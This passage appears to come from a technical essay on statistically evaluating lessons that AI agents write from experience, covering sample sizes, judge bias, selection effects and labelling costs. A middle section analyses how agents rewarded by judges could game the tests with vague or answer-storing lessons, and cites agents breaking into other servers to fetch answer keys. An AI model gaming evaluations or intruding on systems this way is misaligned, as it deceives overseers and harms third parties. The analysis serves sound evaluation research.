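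The admission rule uses very small samples. A lesson that fails in 10% of the situations in the falsification tests still has a 19% chance of passing all 16. Even after 16 passes, the true failure rate could be as high as 17% at 95% confidence. The stricter version of the rule requires about 200 tests without a single failure to certify a failure rate of at most 5%. This assumes three candidate lessons and a total error risk of 5%, split equally among the three measurements.

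Judge errors mean that even larger samples are needed. If a judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures, success rates of 60% and 65% appear as 58% and 62%. Detecting this smaller difference takes about 2,350 tasks per version instead of 1,470.

If the judge treats the two versions differently, running more tasks only makes the evaluator more certain of a wrong result. Suppose the lesson has no effect on success but makes the agent's reports sound more confident, so the judge accepts 20% of failures instead of 10%. Both versions solve 60% of tasks, yet the judge reports 58% without the lesson and 62% with it, the same scores as when a lesson adds five points.

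### Lessons chosen on the cases that score them

Chance distorts the results more when an evaluator tests many lessons and keeps the best. Suppose 20 lessons have no effect, and the evaluator runs the agent 50 times with each lesson and 50 times without it, on tasks that the agent solves 60% of the time. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to add about 18 percentage points, but it will add nothing on fresh tasks.

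The admission rule's gain measure is vulnerable to this because it uses only eight tasks. If the agent solves each task half the time and the runs are independent, a useless lesson will show a gain about 40% of the time. With three useless candidates, each tested on its own eight tasks, the chance that at least one shows a gain is 79%. The falsification and regression tests would stop some of these lessons, but the measured gains of those that pass would still be too high.

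Using fresh cases for the final score solves this problem. Tang and colleagues require fresh cases for their statistical guarantee whenever the system has narrowed a lesson after seeing its failures. Their alternative is to count every lesson the process could have produced and set a stricter standard from the start. Under the assumptions above, raising the number of possible lessons from 3 to 300 increases the required falsification tests only from about 200 to about 300. But the evaluator has to fix the full list of possible lessons in advance, which is difficult when a model can write almost anything.

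Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams use one public benchmark to improve their systems, they gradually select methods that suit its tasks. Secret test sets reduce this problem until their contents leak. Generating new tasks with a program, as in Continual-ARC, helps for longer, but few office tasks have such a generator.

### Lessons written to pass the test

These problems become worse when an agent has something to gain from a good score. Developers already use judges' verdicts as rewards in training, according to the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026). If they rewarded lessons in this way, an agent could learn to exploit the weaknesses of each test:

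| Property tested | Lesson that passes | Why it is a poor lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | "The export failed at step 4" | It gives no advice |
| Absence of harm | "Exports can sometimes fail" | It changes nothing |
| Calibration | A list of obvious facts, each with 0.99 confidence | The agent already knew them |
| Gain on fixed cases | The answers to those cases | It does not help with other tasks |

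A judge's weaknesses would also affect how an agent words its lessons. The LoCoMo judge that penfieldlabs tested accepted most vague wrong answers, so training an agent on its scores would reward vague writing. Prompting could have a similar effect without training. An agent told to write lessons that survive falsification might attach so many conditions that the lessons never apply.

Testing several properties together blocks the simplest of these strategies. The admission rule requires a gain as well as low harm, so "Exports can sometimes fail" would not pass. A lesson that stores the answers would still pass if the test cases stayed the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into other organisations' servers to get answer keys. A lesson giving the location of such a key could be faithful, true and well calibrated, and could transfer to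 every other task in the benchmark. Only a test that examines how the agent got its answers would reveal the problem.

Judges that run their own checks could help, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* found that their advantage over simpler judges was uneven. Evaluators can also use one judge for training and another for the final score. They should then compare the second judge's judgments with people's again after training, since the earlier comparison covers only lessons written before the agent was trained against a judge. The training experiments by Wang, Gu and colleagues rewarded agents for completing tasks, so they do not show how quickly an agent would learn to exploit a test of lessons.

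### What the remedies cost

Checking a judge against human labels takes a manageable amount of work. *Skill Coverage* (2026) first has two people label a sample of preset size, to see whether people can apply the criteria consistently. The judge then labels the same sample, and the researchers freeze its instructions only if it agrees with the people well enough. At the 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory that Pisupati and colleagues report, two people would need a combined 67 to 100 hours to each label 100 trajectories. If the judge agreed with them 90% of the time, the margin of error on that rate would be about 6 percentage points.

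Detailed labels take far more work. The annotators for OSWorld-Pro spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and over 5,000 hours on the whole set. The most expensive judge labelled the same set for about $250, but made the errors about progress and possibility described above.

Separating the sources of credit requires more episodes. Running all four conditions from the table on the same 470 tasks takes 1,880 episodes for one lesson, or 188,000 for a store of 100. A large research project could manage this, since Tang and colleagues estimate that theirs used about 1.35 million verifier calls, but it is far too much for an agent that writes new lessons every day. The tests that admit lessons under Tang and colleagues' rule typically need only 20 to 40 verifier calls per candidate, but they provide much weaker evidence.

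Spreading the 470 tasks over many lessons of the same kind, such as those that state a condition, takes less compute. This estimates the average effect of that kind of lesson but does not show which individual lessons are bad.

A larger budget cannot fully make up for missing cases. Tang and colleagues show how much their guarantee weakens when real work differs from the tests. If 10% of real tasks are of a kind the tests leave out, a certified failure rate of 5% could rise to as much as 15% in use. To apply this correction, an evaluator has to estimate how common the missing cases are.
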